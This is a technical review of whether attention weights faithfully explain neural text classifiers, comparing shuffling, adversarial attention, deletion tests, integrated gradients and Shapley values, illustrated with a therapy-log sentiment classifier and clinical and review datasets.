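A signed contribution gives the direction of a word's effect under the attention weights the network computed, but it can't show whether the prediction depended on those weights. If the classifier would have labeled a log "negative" under almost any attention weights, a therapist can learn little about the reason for that label from a high weight on "worried". To test whether the prediction depends on the weights, researchers can overwrite them, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and see how the class probabilities change.

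Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran the best-known tests of this kind. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and substituting very different weights should change the prediction. Neither held consistently in their experiments.

### Comparing, shuffling and replacing the weights

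Most of their networks had the same basic design as the therapy-log classifier. Two of the tasks were to classify sentiment, one in single sentences from film reviews and the other in whole reviews. Two others used hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of health records. The network had to predict whether a summary carried the diagnosis code for diabetes in one task, and whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic in the other.

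Jain and Wallace computed two scores for every word to compare with its attention weight. One was a gradient score, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The other was a leave-one-out score, the change in the output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings within each text using Kendall's tau. The table gives the mean for each of the two classes in a task:

| Task | Average length in words | Recurrent encoder, gradient | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradient |
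|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

A tau of 0.40 means the two scores rank about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The gradient and leave-one-out scores generally correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

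Jain and Wallace acknowledge that tau has a weakness here. It counts every pair of words, and in a 2,000-word summary most pairs consist of two words that hardly matter. Attention weights could match the other scores on the few important words and still get a low tau. Jain and Wallace answer that this noise should have lowered the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores just as much, but it did not.

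The last column comes from a much simpler network with no recurrent layer, in which each hidden state depends only on the word itself. Its attention weights agreed far better with gradients, and it classified texts about as well. Some of that agreement follows from the arithmetic. A word can affect the output only through its own hidden state, which the network multiplies by the word's attention weight, so the weight is a factor in the gradient. The simple network also ignores word order, which is a serious drawback for therapy logs because it can't distinguish "not worried, just tired" from "not tired, just worried".

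In the next experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states of a trained network and shuffled the attention weights among the words. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small, even when a single word had held most of the weight. But shuffling changed the predictions a lot for summaries that the network had classified as diabetic. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these summaries are almost enough to identify diabetes, so the prediction drops when those words lose their attention weight.

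Finally, they searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction nearly unchanged. For classification, "nearly unchanged" meant that the probability moved by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights a and b with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(a, b) = ½ Σ_i a_i ln(a_i / m_i) + ½ Σ_i b_i ln(b_i / m_i)

Here m_i is the average of a_i and b_i. The JSD is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69, its maximum, when they fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" (from "what a waste of time"), while the alternative weights highlighted "was". The predicted probability that the review was positive was 0.01 in both cases. The diabetic summaries were again an exception, since very different weights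 usually changed the prediction.

### Why the weights can matter so little

Suppose a text has two words with hidden states (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.05), and the output vector w is (2, −2). The evidence w · h_i is then 2 for the first word and 1.8 for the second. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 1.98 and the probability is 0.879. If we swap the weights, the total is 1.82 and the probability is 0.861. The two sets of weights have a JSD of 0.37, so their heat maps would look very different, but the probability changes by less than 0.02. Any other attention weights would keep the probability between 0.858 and 0.881, because a weighted average always lies between the numbers it averages.

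Suppose instead that the other word keeps a neutral hidden state of (0.5, 0.5), which gives evidence of 0. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a probability of 0.858, and swapping them gives 0.550. The weights matter here because the hidden states differ. A recurrent encoder tends to make hidden states alike, since it carries information from each word to its neighbours. In "i felt very worried", the hidden state at "felt" may contain much of the evidence from "worried", so the network can reach the same prediction by putting its weight on either word.

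Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, checked whether this happens in real classifiers. They passed each word's hidden state through the output layer separately, as if that word had all the attention. If only the relevant words carried evidence, most words in a two-class task would give a probability near 0.5. In the film-review sentences, the average over all words was 0.71 when the network's prediction was correct. In one example they plot, nearly every word gave about the same probability as the whole sentence. The averages were lower for longer texts, at 0.63 for full reviews and 0.57 for the anaemia summaries.

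They also measured how much shuffling the weights lowered F1. It fell by 5 percentage points for sentences, 13 for full reviews and 22 for anaemia, and it fell to zero for diabetes. So the weights often matter little in short texts, but in long clinical documents, where a network has to pick out a few words from two thousand, it can fail badly without them. Therapy logs are presumably closer in length to the review sentences.

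A further experiment supports the explanation from mixing. When Tutek and Šnajder stacked more recurrent layers, which gives the words more opportunity to exchange information, the predictions became less sensitive to the weights. With one, two and three layers, shuffling lowered F1 on full reviews by 13.4, 3.8 and 1.4 points. They call these results preliminary. (They also found that training methods which keep each hidden state close to its own word make the weights matter more.)

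### The case for the learned weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights using parameters trained together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text. They therefore didn't show that any trained network would produce the alternative weights, let alone do so consistently across a dataset.

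Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that the search was bound to succeed. A two-class prediction depends on a single number, and for the average film review the model combines 179 numbers to produce it. Whenever a two-class text has at least three words, some other set of weights gives exactly the same output, because there are more weights than conditions to satisfy. With the four classes of the therapy-log study, five words are enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter see attention as one of several possible explanations, and they don't think a second explanation makes the first meaningless.

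Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest was to train the network with equal attention weights for all words and see how much worse it performed. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, from 0.902 to 0.879 for film reviews and from 0.831 to 0.822 for the sentence task, which they considered borderline. It fell by less than 0.01 on two news-topic tasks, and they dropped those because attention weights can't explain much if the classifier doesn't need attention.

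These losses are much smaller than the ones Tutek and Šnajder found when they imposed equal weights on a network that had already learned its own. For anaemia, the loss was 3.9 points with equal weights from the start and 21.6 points with equal weights imposed afterwards. For film reviews, the losses were 2.3 and 10.0 points. A network evidently learns hidden states that suit equal weights if it trains with them, but comes to rely on its own weights if it learns those instead. This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that the weights and the other layers depend on each other.

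Next, they trained the same network eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary without manipulation. The weights were surprisingly stable for the review sentences but varied a great deal for summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these summaries less impressive. Word lists from a single training run may also partly reflect the random start.

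Their most interesting test transferred the weights to another network. They took the attention weights from the recurrent classifier and used them as fixed weights in a simple network that looks at each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should be of no use there. The table gives F1 for the simple network with different sources of weights:

| Source of weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences | Film reviews |
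|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Learned by an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the recurrent network's weights, it also outperformed a recurrent network with equal weights on all four tasks. The weights must therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. However, some of the gain may come from hints about the answer contained in the weights. A recurrent network computes its weights after reading the whole text, so it could put more weight on pleasant words when the text as a whole is positive.

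In the fourth test, shown in the last row of the table, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks as adversaries. An adversary learns to match the original network's predictions on every text while making its attention weights as different as possible. Its training minimises the gap between the two networks' predictions minus λ times the difference between their attention weights, so a larger λ pushes the attention weights further apart. An adversary's attention weights come from a single set of parameters that has to work for all texts, unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace searched for.

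Wiegreffe and Pinter found such adversaries for all four tasks. The ones they highlight have an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51 from the original weights and match the original model's F1 almost exactly. A more extreme adversary for film reviews, reported in their full results, has a JSD of 0.615 and an F1 of 0.905, and its predictions differ from the original's by only 0.022 on average. On that task, a complete network can classify as well as the original with almost entirely different weights. The diabetes model was much harder to manipulate, since F1 had dropped to 0.690 when the JSD reached 0.646.

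The adversaries' weights usually did badly in the simple network, and for both sentiment tasks they did much worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the adversaries' weights are not as good as the original ones. That is true if the weights are meant to show which words are informative about the label. But the film-review adversary still classified reviews well, so its weights must have been a poor guide to how it did so. A therapist who sees only the highlights cannot tell whether the classifier is more like the original or the adversary. A developer can even train a classifier so that its weights look innocuous while it relies on something else.

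Tutek and Šnajder argued that this test may make different weights look harder to find than they are. The adversary has to copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data. They also argued that a high JSD doesn't show whether the new weights are misleading or a reasonable alternative that highlights other relevant words.

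The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace established that a recurrent classifier would often have made the same prediction with other attention weights, so in those cases one can't say it made the prediction because it gave certain words high weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter established that ordinary training produces weights that are far from arbitrary. Both can be true of the same network. Training may teach it to give informative words high weights, while its encoder spreads their information so widely that the prediction no longer depends on those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves write that their results should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention.

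For the therapy-log list, this is a reason to think that "worried" and "anxious" are informative about the labels across many logs, but it doesn't justify telling a client that a particular log was classified as negative because of the word "worried". Shickel and colleagues did not compare their network with one that used equal weights, so it isn't clear how much it needed its attention layer.

### Weights that no output can reveal

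Transformers have a version of the same problem inside every attention head. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call a head's weights identifiable if one could work them out from the head's output and the vectors it averages. They prove that the weights are not identifiable when the text is long enough.

If a head averages value vectors of d numbers each, keeping its output for one token fixed places at most d conditions on the weights. The weights must also sum to one. With n tokens, this leaves at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. Because every weight is positive, small enough changes keep them all positive.

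Suppose three tokens have value vectors of one number each, 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A heat map would show one dominant word in the first case and two equally important words in the second, even though the rest of the network receives the same number in both.

In the standard version of BERT, d is 64, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 ways to change each token's weights in a head. In Brunner and colleagues' measurements, texts of fewer than 64 tokens did not have this problem, so short therapy logs may avoid it too. The proof shows only that other weights exist, not that they look very different. If one token has nearly all the weight, the weights may have little room to change.

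Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, and call the rest effective attention. Its correlation with the raw weights fell as texts got longer. It also lacked the raw weights' large peak on BERT's separator marker in the middle layers, which fits Clark and colleagues' finding that attention to the separator has little effect there. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to one, so it is harder to read as a set of shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights non-negative and summing to one. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) changes the network instead, for example by using value vectors as long as the token vectors and adding the heads' outputs rather than joining them end to end.

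Brunner and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how much of each hidden state still comes from the word at its position. The median was 30.6% after BERT's first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Their texts averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is still about six times what each token would contribute if all contributed equally. The word was still the largest contributor to its own hidden state in 70% of cases after the last layer, and a simple learned transformation could recover the original word 93% of the time. A weight on the position of "worried" is therefore usually related to that word, but it also reflects a good deal of the surrounding text. Adding up the weights on a position over several layers is more doubtful, because the mixture at that position changes with each layer.

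### A large weight on a small vector

Like rollout, raw weights leave out the length of the value vectors. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

In BERT, markers and punctuation received very large weights but contributed little because their vectors were small. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, so the two largely cancelled out, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Vector length typically varied by about 22% around its average within a head, so correcting for it would change the ranking of ordinary words somewhat but not overturn it.

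The correction could matter more for very common words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to rarity (0.06). BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of words such as "the" by shrinking their vectors, not by giving them less weight. Summed attention already favours frequent words, and because it leaves out vector length, it would overstate "i" and "the" even more.

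Length alone is an incomplete measure because it leaves out direction. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the output. The signed contributions in a recurrent classifier account for both length and direction.

### Large language models

Attention sinks, the subject of much recent work on transformers, are tokens that receive a huge amount of attention but contribute little meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines them by this mismatch and counts BERT's markers among the early examples. In today's language models, the first token of the text is a typical sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that some tokens behave normally in the early layers and become sinks only later, at layer 22 in one case. Excluding only the opening marker from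 a word list may therefore leave other sinks in it.

When a marker acts as a sink, its large weight can still affect the output, even though the marker has no meaning a reader could use. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that the usual kind of sink, which has a small value vector, also has a function. When the researchers set the first token's value vector to zero in most layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, heads that had been contributing almost nothing began to add weak, noisy information that the sink had been cancelling.

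Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in language models, which raised the attention on these tokens by 16–24%. The models' predictions did not improve. The change had no effect in GPT-2 and a small Llama model, possibly harmed a larger one, and produced gains and losses in a fourth model that roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, not the attention they receive. This goes slightly beyond their evidence. They ran the Llama tests with only two random seeds, and they confirmed the increase in attention only between tokens five positions apart, while the main null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

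The old objection to separating the weights from the rest of the network also applies here. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) restates it for transformers, arguing that changing the weights without retraining puts a model into a state that training would never produce. This objection is strong when the output changes, because the unnatural state could have caused the change. It is weaker when the output stays the same, as in many of Jain and Wallace's tests, because the disruption did not alter the prediction.

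Attention to a negation can also fail to show whether a model acted on it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model was told not to use a certain word but sometimes used it anyway. At the moment of decision, the average attention on "Do not" was 0.006 whether the model obeyed or failed. The forbidden word received 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed, so an attention display would have looked the same in both cases.

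Those figures are averages over many heads, however, and an average can hide a few heads that do make a difference. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes how the weakness of raw weights as evidence led researchers to intervene on individual heads instead. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a practical way to use such differences. They give every head its own coefficient and score a piece of text by adding up the attention it receives from each head, multiplied by that head's coefficient:

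score(s) = Σ_h θ_h × attention_h(s)

Here s is the word or sentence being scored, the sum runs over all heads in all layers, and θ_h is the coefficient of head h. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 example texts and hid a random half of the tokens from the model, 32 times for each text. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted how the probability of the model's original answer changed. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text afterwards takes less computation than a single run.

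Plain averaging over the heads did quite poorly for one of their models, Phi-3.5-mini. The learned coefficients consistently did better than averages and gradients, and about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every new text. Coefficients learned from a general collection of texts worked almost as well as those learned from the task itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on summaries and answers to questions, not on valence, but the same procedure should work for a language model that answers "negative" or "positive". Adding up the resulting scores over many logs would give a better-founded word list than adding up raw weights. The attention weights evidently contain information about which words a model depends on, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to remove words to find out which heads provide it.

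## Removing words, and comparing attention with other attribution methods

A deletion test removes words from a text and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes. Jain and Wallace kept the words and changed the attention weights, but a therapist who sees "worried" highlighted will mostly want to know whether the label depends on that word. Deletion tests can also compare attention with other attribution methods, since any method that scores words gives an order for removing them.

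### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined two scores for such tests. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the text x, and let r be the words that an explanation picks out:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the predicted probability drops when the chosen words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures the drop when only those words are kept, so lower is better, even though the name suggests the opposite.

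Here are some invented outputs for the log "i was worried and anxious all day":

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| i was worried and anxious all day | 0.95 |
| i was and anxious all day | 0.93 |
| i was worried and all day | 0.92 |
| i was and all day | 0.40 |
| worried anxious | 0.90 |

An explanation that includes both "worried" and "anxious" has a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.05, both good scores. An explanation that includes only "worried" has a comprehensiveness of 0.02, because "anxious" alone keeps the prediction high. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean either that a word is irrelevant or that another word provides the same evidence.

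Attention gives every word a weight, so a tester has to decide how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words from film reviews and averaged the results. Their network had an attention layer on top of BERT and a recurrent encoder. They also tried LIME, an attribution method that runs the classifier on many copies of a text with random words removed and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

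| Order of removal | Match with human highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with the passages people marked as reasons, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. LIME's agreement with people was close to random, but it had the best scores on both deletion measures. Someone who chose a method by looking at the highlights would probably have chosen the wrong one. Attention still did much better than random removal, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues deleted words from life stories.

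### How many items it takes to change the label

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked how many items they had to remove before the predicted class changed. They removed items by setting their attention weights to zero, then rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. Their networks were variants of Yang and colleagues' design and classified questions by topic or reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

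Removing the item with the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. But in the recurrent networks with two attention levels, removing it changed the predicted class in only about 9–14% of texts. This is surprisingly few, given that the final layer of those networks weighs sentences and a text typically had ten or fewer.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. They compared four orders: by attention weight, by gradient (how fast the probability of the predicted class rises with each weight), by the product of the two, and at random. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order. In 10 of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often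 as it needed more. The product order often needed slightly fewer than the gradient order. For several combinations of network and dataset, at least half of the texts kept their predicted class until all or nearly all of the items were removed.

Part of the gradient's advantage probably comes from its sign. The gradient order starts with the items that most support the predicted class, while the attention order mixes them with items that count against it, and removing those strengthens the prediction. However, attention was often better at finding a single decisive item. Removing the first item changed the label more often with the attention order than with the gradient order in 14 of the 24 networks tested, a total that includes those without an encoder. Ordering items by the product of gradient and attention weight changed the label more often than attention alone in all 24, so the weights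 evidently add something that the gradients lack.

Chrysostomou and Aletras repeated the comparison by removing the words themselves. The table gives the average share of words they had to remove before the label changed, across five encoders and two kinds of attention:

| Task | Attention | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
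| Type of anaemia | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Drug reactions in tweets | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| News topics | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The sentences in the first row had 20 words on average, so a change of label took about nine removals in attention order, which is too many for those words to be much of an explanation. The encoder made a large difference. In product order, the average fraction of words removed was 0.17 for a network that processes each word separately, 0.43 for the kind of recurrent encoder in the therapy-log classifier, and 0.52 for BERT. Serrano and Smith found the same pattern, and in their networks without an encoder, attention was about as good a guide as the gradient, or better.

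Label changes would be an awkward measure for therapy logs. Serrano and Smith had to exclude texts whose label stayed the same even after they removed everything. Most logs in the 2017 study were negative, so a classifier might well label an empty log negative, in which case deleting words could not be relied on to change a negative log's label. The drop in the label's probability would be more informative.

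### The objection that the altered texts are unnatural

Removing words can leave text such as "i was and all day", and the classifier has probably never seen anything similar. The prediction might therefore fall because the text is strange, even if the missing words were unimportant. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) measured how far altered texts lie from normal ones in a language model's vector space. The distance was 8.6 for texts with words removed and 4.1 for texts with whole sentences removed.

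Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a more careful version of the objection. They accept that if we remove a word from a classifier's input and the output changes, the removal caused the change. But the output for a text unlike the training data depends on things that data didn't determine, such as the network's random starting values. Suppose we train BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then measure each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. Every score depends on BERT's prediction for an input containing only the mask token, which it wasn't trained to classify.

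One reply is to replace words with something neutral. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and checked how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa retained. The models retained the most accuracy when the words were replaced with BERT's mask token or when the network was stopped from attending to the removed positions. Deleting the words left accuracy up to 4.7 percentage points below the best method on sentiment, and replacing their vectors with zeros left it up to 10.5 points below.

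For negations, however, deleting the word may be more natural than replacing it with a mask marker. Deleting "not" from "i am not worried" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, which is the comparison a therapist would want. If a marker replaces "not", the network may treat the marker as "very" or "so".

Another reply, proposed by Hooker and colleagues, is to remove the supposedly important words from the data, train a new network on the altered texts, and measure how much accuracy falls. The altered texts are then normal for the new network. But as Hase and colleagues point out, the method can only evaluate large sets of explanations at once. It also tests what a new network can learn without the words, so a therapist can't use it to find out why the existing classifier labelled one log negative.

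Hase and colleagues prefer to prepare the classifier for altered texts during training. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made the networks up to 22.9 points more accurate on altered texts. When they searched for the words whose removal lowered the probability most, the best comprehensiveness score they found was up to 24 points lower than for ordinary networks. Some of the high deletion scores in earlier work may therefore have come from how unusual the altered texts were. The method is a good choice for a new classifier, but it can't fix a test of one that is already in use.

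### Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values

Leave-one-out is the simplest attribution method based on deletion. The score of word i is

LOO_i = p(x) − p(x without word i)

Removing one word at a time takes n + 1 runs of the classifier for a text of n words, which is little computation for a therapy log. However, this method understates the importance of a word when other words carry the same information. In the example above, "worried" scores 0.02 and "anxious" 0.03, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.55. *Double Trouble* (2021) reports a real case in which a classifier labelled "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" positive with a confidence of 1.0, and the confidence stayed at 1.0 whichever single word was removed.

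Integrated gradients compares the text with a neutral baseline, such as a row of mask markers or vectors of zeros. It moves from the baseline b to the actual input x in small steps and averages the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂x_i dt

F is the classifier's output, t runs from 0 at the baseline b to 1 at the text x, and x_i is one number in a word's vector. A word's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its vector, and it can be positive or negative. The scores in a text add up to F(x) − F(b). The method can take hundreds of passes through the network.

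The steps matter when the output has levelled off. Suppose F is x_1 + x_2, capped at 1, and the value for each of the two words rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the text. At the full text, the sum is 2, so slightly reducing either value leaves F at 1, and the ordinary gradient gives both words zero. Along the path, each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Each word therefore gets 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change of 1.

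Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Each word's score is its average effect when it joins every possible group of the other words:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

S runs over all groups of words that leave out word i, |S| is the number of words in the group, and f(S) is the output when only those words are present. (*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) prints this formula with misplaced factorial signs, which give the wrong weights.) In the example, with the other words kept fixed, "worried" adds 0.52 when "anxious" is absent and 0.02 when it is present, so its value is the average, 0.27. The value of "anxious" is 0.28, and the two values add up to the 0.55 that leave-one-out missed.

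The exact calculation uses every possible group of words, so a ten-word log has 1,024 versions and a thirty-word log has more than a billion. SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values, therefore approximates them, for example by sampling groups and fitting a weighted regression. Shapley values also require outputs for texts with most of their words missing, so the objection about unnatural texts applies to them too. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, since the points between the baseline and the text don't correspond to any words.

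### Integrated gradients on anxious speech

For *Predicting Generalized Anxiety Disorder From Impromptu Speech Transcripts*, Teferra and Rose (2023) recorded 2,000 people online as they spoke for five minutes about why they should get their dream job. The participants also filled in the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety questionnaire with a maximum score of 21. The researchers used Longformer, a transformer that can process long texts, to predict from each transcript whether the speaker scored 10 or more.

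Of the 2,000 people, 620 reached that threshold. Teferra and Rose randomly dropped people from the other group until both had 620. The transformer's AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.58 for a logistic regression on LIWC word categories. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen person above the threshold gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen person below it, so 0.5 is chance. The test set had about 248 people, which puts the margin of error on 0.64 at roughly ±0.07. The transformer may predict better than the regression, but this result leaves a good deal of doubt.

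The researchers applied integrated gradients to every transcript and counted how often each token had a score beyond ±0.05. These are the tokens that often scored highly in both directions:

| Token | High scores | Towards anxious | Towards not anxious |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3,459 | 88% | 12% |
| Silent pause | 14,490 | 20% | 80% |
| Filled pause ("um", "uh") | 3,434 | 59% | 41% |
| and | 1,595 | 57% | 43% |

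None of these words expresses worry, but the table leaves out words that always pushed the prediction the same way. The signs are a clear advantage over attention, which could only have marked "I" as prominent. Teferra and Rose read the contexts and found, for example, that "I" tended to count towards "not anxious" when it was the first word of the speech. They suggest that confident people may start by introducing themselves, but this interpretation rests on patterns they picked out by eye in a classifier that is often wrong.

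The result for pauses is harder to trust. The transcription software marked each silent pause with a full stop, and a transformer trained on written text may treat full stops as ends of sentences. In the same study, full stops had a weak positive correlation with anxiety scores (0.12), but integrated gradients scored most of them as evidence against anxiety. Both findings can be true if the effect of a pause depends on its context. A deletion test on the full stops would have helped to check the attributions.

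Speakers who were more anxious used slightly more negations (correlation 0.07), the opposite of what Stade and colleagues found in diagnostic interviews.

### How far the methods agree

Attribution methods often disagree, which makes it hard to use any of them as a standard for judging attention weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. It argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods measure the same thing, with the same output, baseline and way of removing words. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the text, while a Shapley value measures the effect of removing whole words, so there is no reason to expect them to rank words the same way.

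In recent comparisons, attribution methods agree more on which items matter than on their order. In *PLEX* (2025), a new method and LIME ranked the same word first for nearly 80% of sentences in an emotion-detection task, but their top three words overlapped by only about 50%. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on credit data. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation among those eight was 0.43, and the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

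*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored the internal features of a language model on a sentiment task. SHAP, integrated gradients and another gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. A small classifier's learned weights for the same features correlated with any of these methods at 0.04 at most. A learned weight can be a poor guide to the effect of the feature it multiplies, and attention weights carry the same risk, although the weights in this study were not attention weights.

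*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that methods based on attention alone did notably worse than SHAP at explaining text classifiers. A method that combined attention with gradients did about as well as SHAP and needed only one forward and one backward pass. In a preliminary check on selected sentences, raw attention weights correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the joint effects of word pairs. In the film reviews that Kancharla inspected, integrated gradients consistently picked out adjectives, negations and intensifiers, while SHAP's scores for single words were often noisy.

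The best method also depends on the network. On film reviews, Chrysostomou and Aletras had to remove 7% of the words in integrated-gradients order to change the label of a recurrent classifier, and 18% in leave-one-out order. With BERT, the order reversed, at 43% for integrated gradients and 23% for leave-one-out. Hase and colleagues found that trying many random sets of words and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, with the same amount of computation. The search had an advantage because it optimized the score directly. Still, anyone who wants to know which words a prediction depends on can search for them directly, and for a short log this takes fairly little computation.

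### Training networks for more faithful attention

If attention fails because the encoder mixes the words together, one remedy is to limit the mixing. Tutek and Šnajder gave their recurrent classifiers an extra objective for each word. One version adds a penalty to the training loss when a hidden state h_i moves away from the vector e_i of its own word:

penalty = (δ / n) Σ_i |h_i − e_i|²

Here n is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version hides 15% of the words at random and trains the network to guess them, which also forces it to keep information about individual words. The table shows F1 in percent, followed by the points lost when the researchers shuffled the attention weights:

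| Task | Ordinary training | Penalty | Guessing hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84.2 / 5.0 | 83.5 / 18.0 | 82.8 / 15.6 |
| Film reviews | 88.3 / 13.4 | 87.1 / 43.3 | 87.5 / 26.5 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 / 22.4 | 91.3 / 27.6 | 89.7 / 37.7 |

The predictions came to depend much more on the weights, with a small loss of accuracy. But with another common attention formula, guessing hidden words made the sentence classifier slightly less sensitive to shuffling. Sensitivity to the weights is only part of faithfulness, and these experiments did not delete the highlighted words. Tutek and Šnajder say the method is not foolproof.

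*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) used a similar idea, training recurrent networks to keep their hidden states different from one another. In a removal test like Serrano and Smith's, with removals made in order of attention, these networks' labels changed after far fewer removals than an ordinary network's.

Chrysostomou and Aletras left the encoder alone and added a score s_i for each word that ignores its context:

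c = Σ_i a_i s_i h_i

In the simplest version, the network learns one number per vocabulary word, multiplies the word's vector by it, and adds up the entries to get s_i. The classifiers stayed about as accurate as before. When words were removed in order of attention times gradient, the average share that had to be removed to change the label fell from 0.32 to 0.17 with one attention formula and from 0.41 to 0.21 with the other. For the anaemia summaries, this meant removing about 44 words instead of 220.

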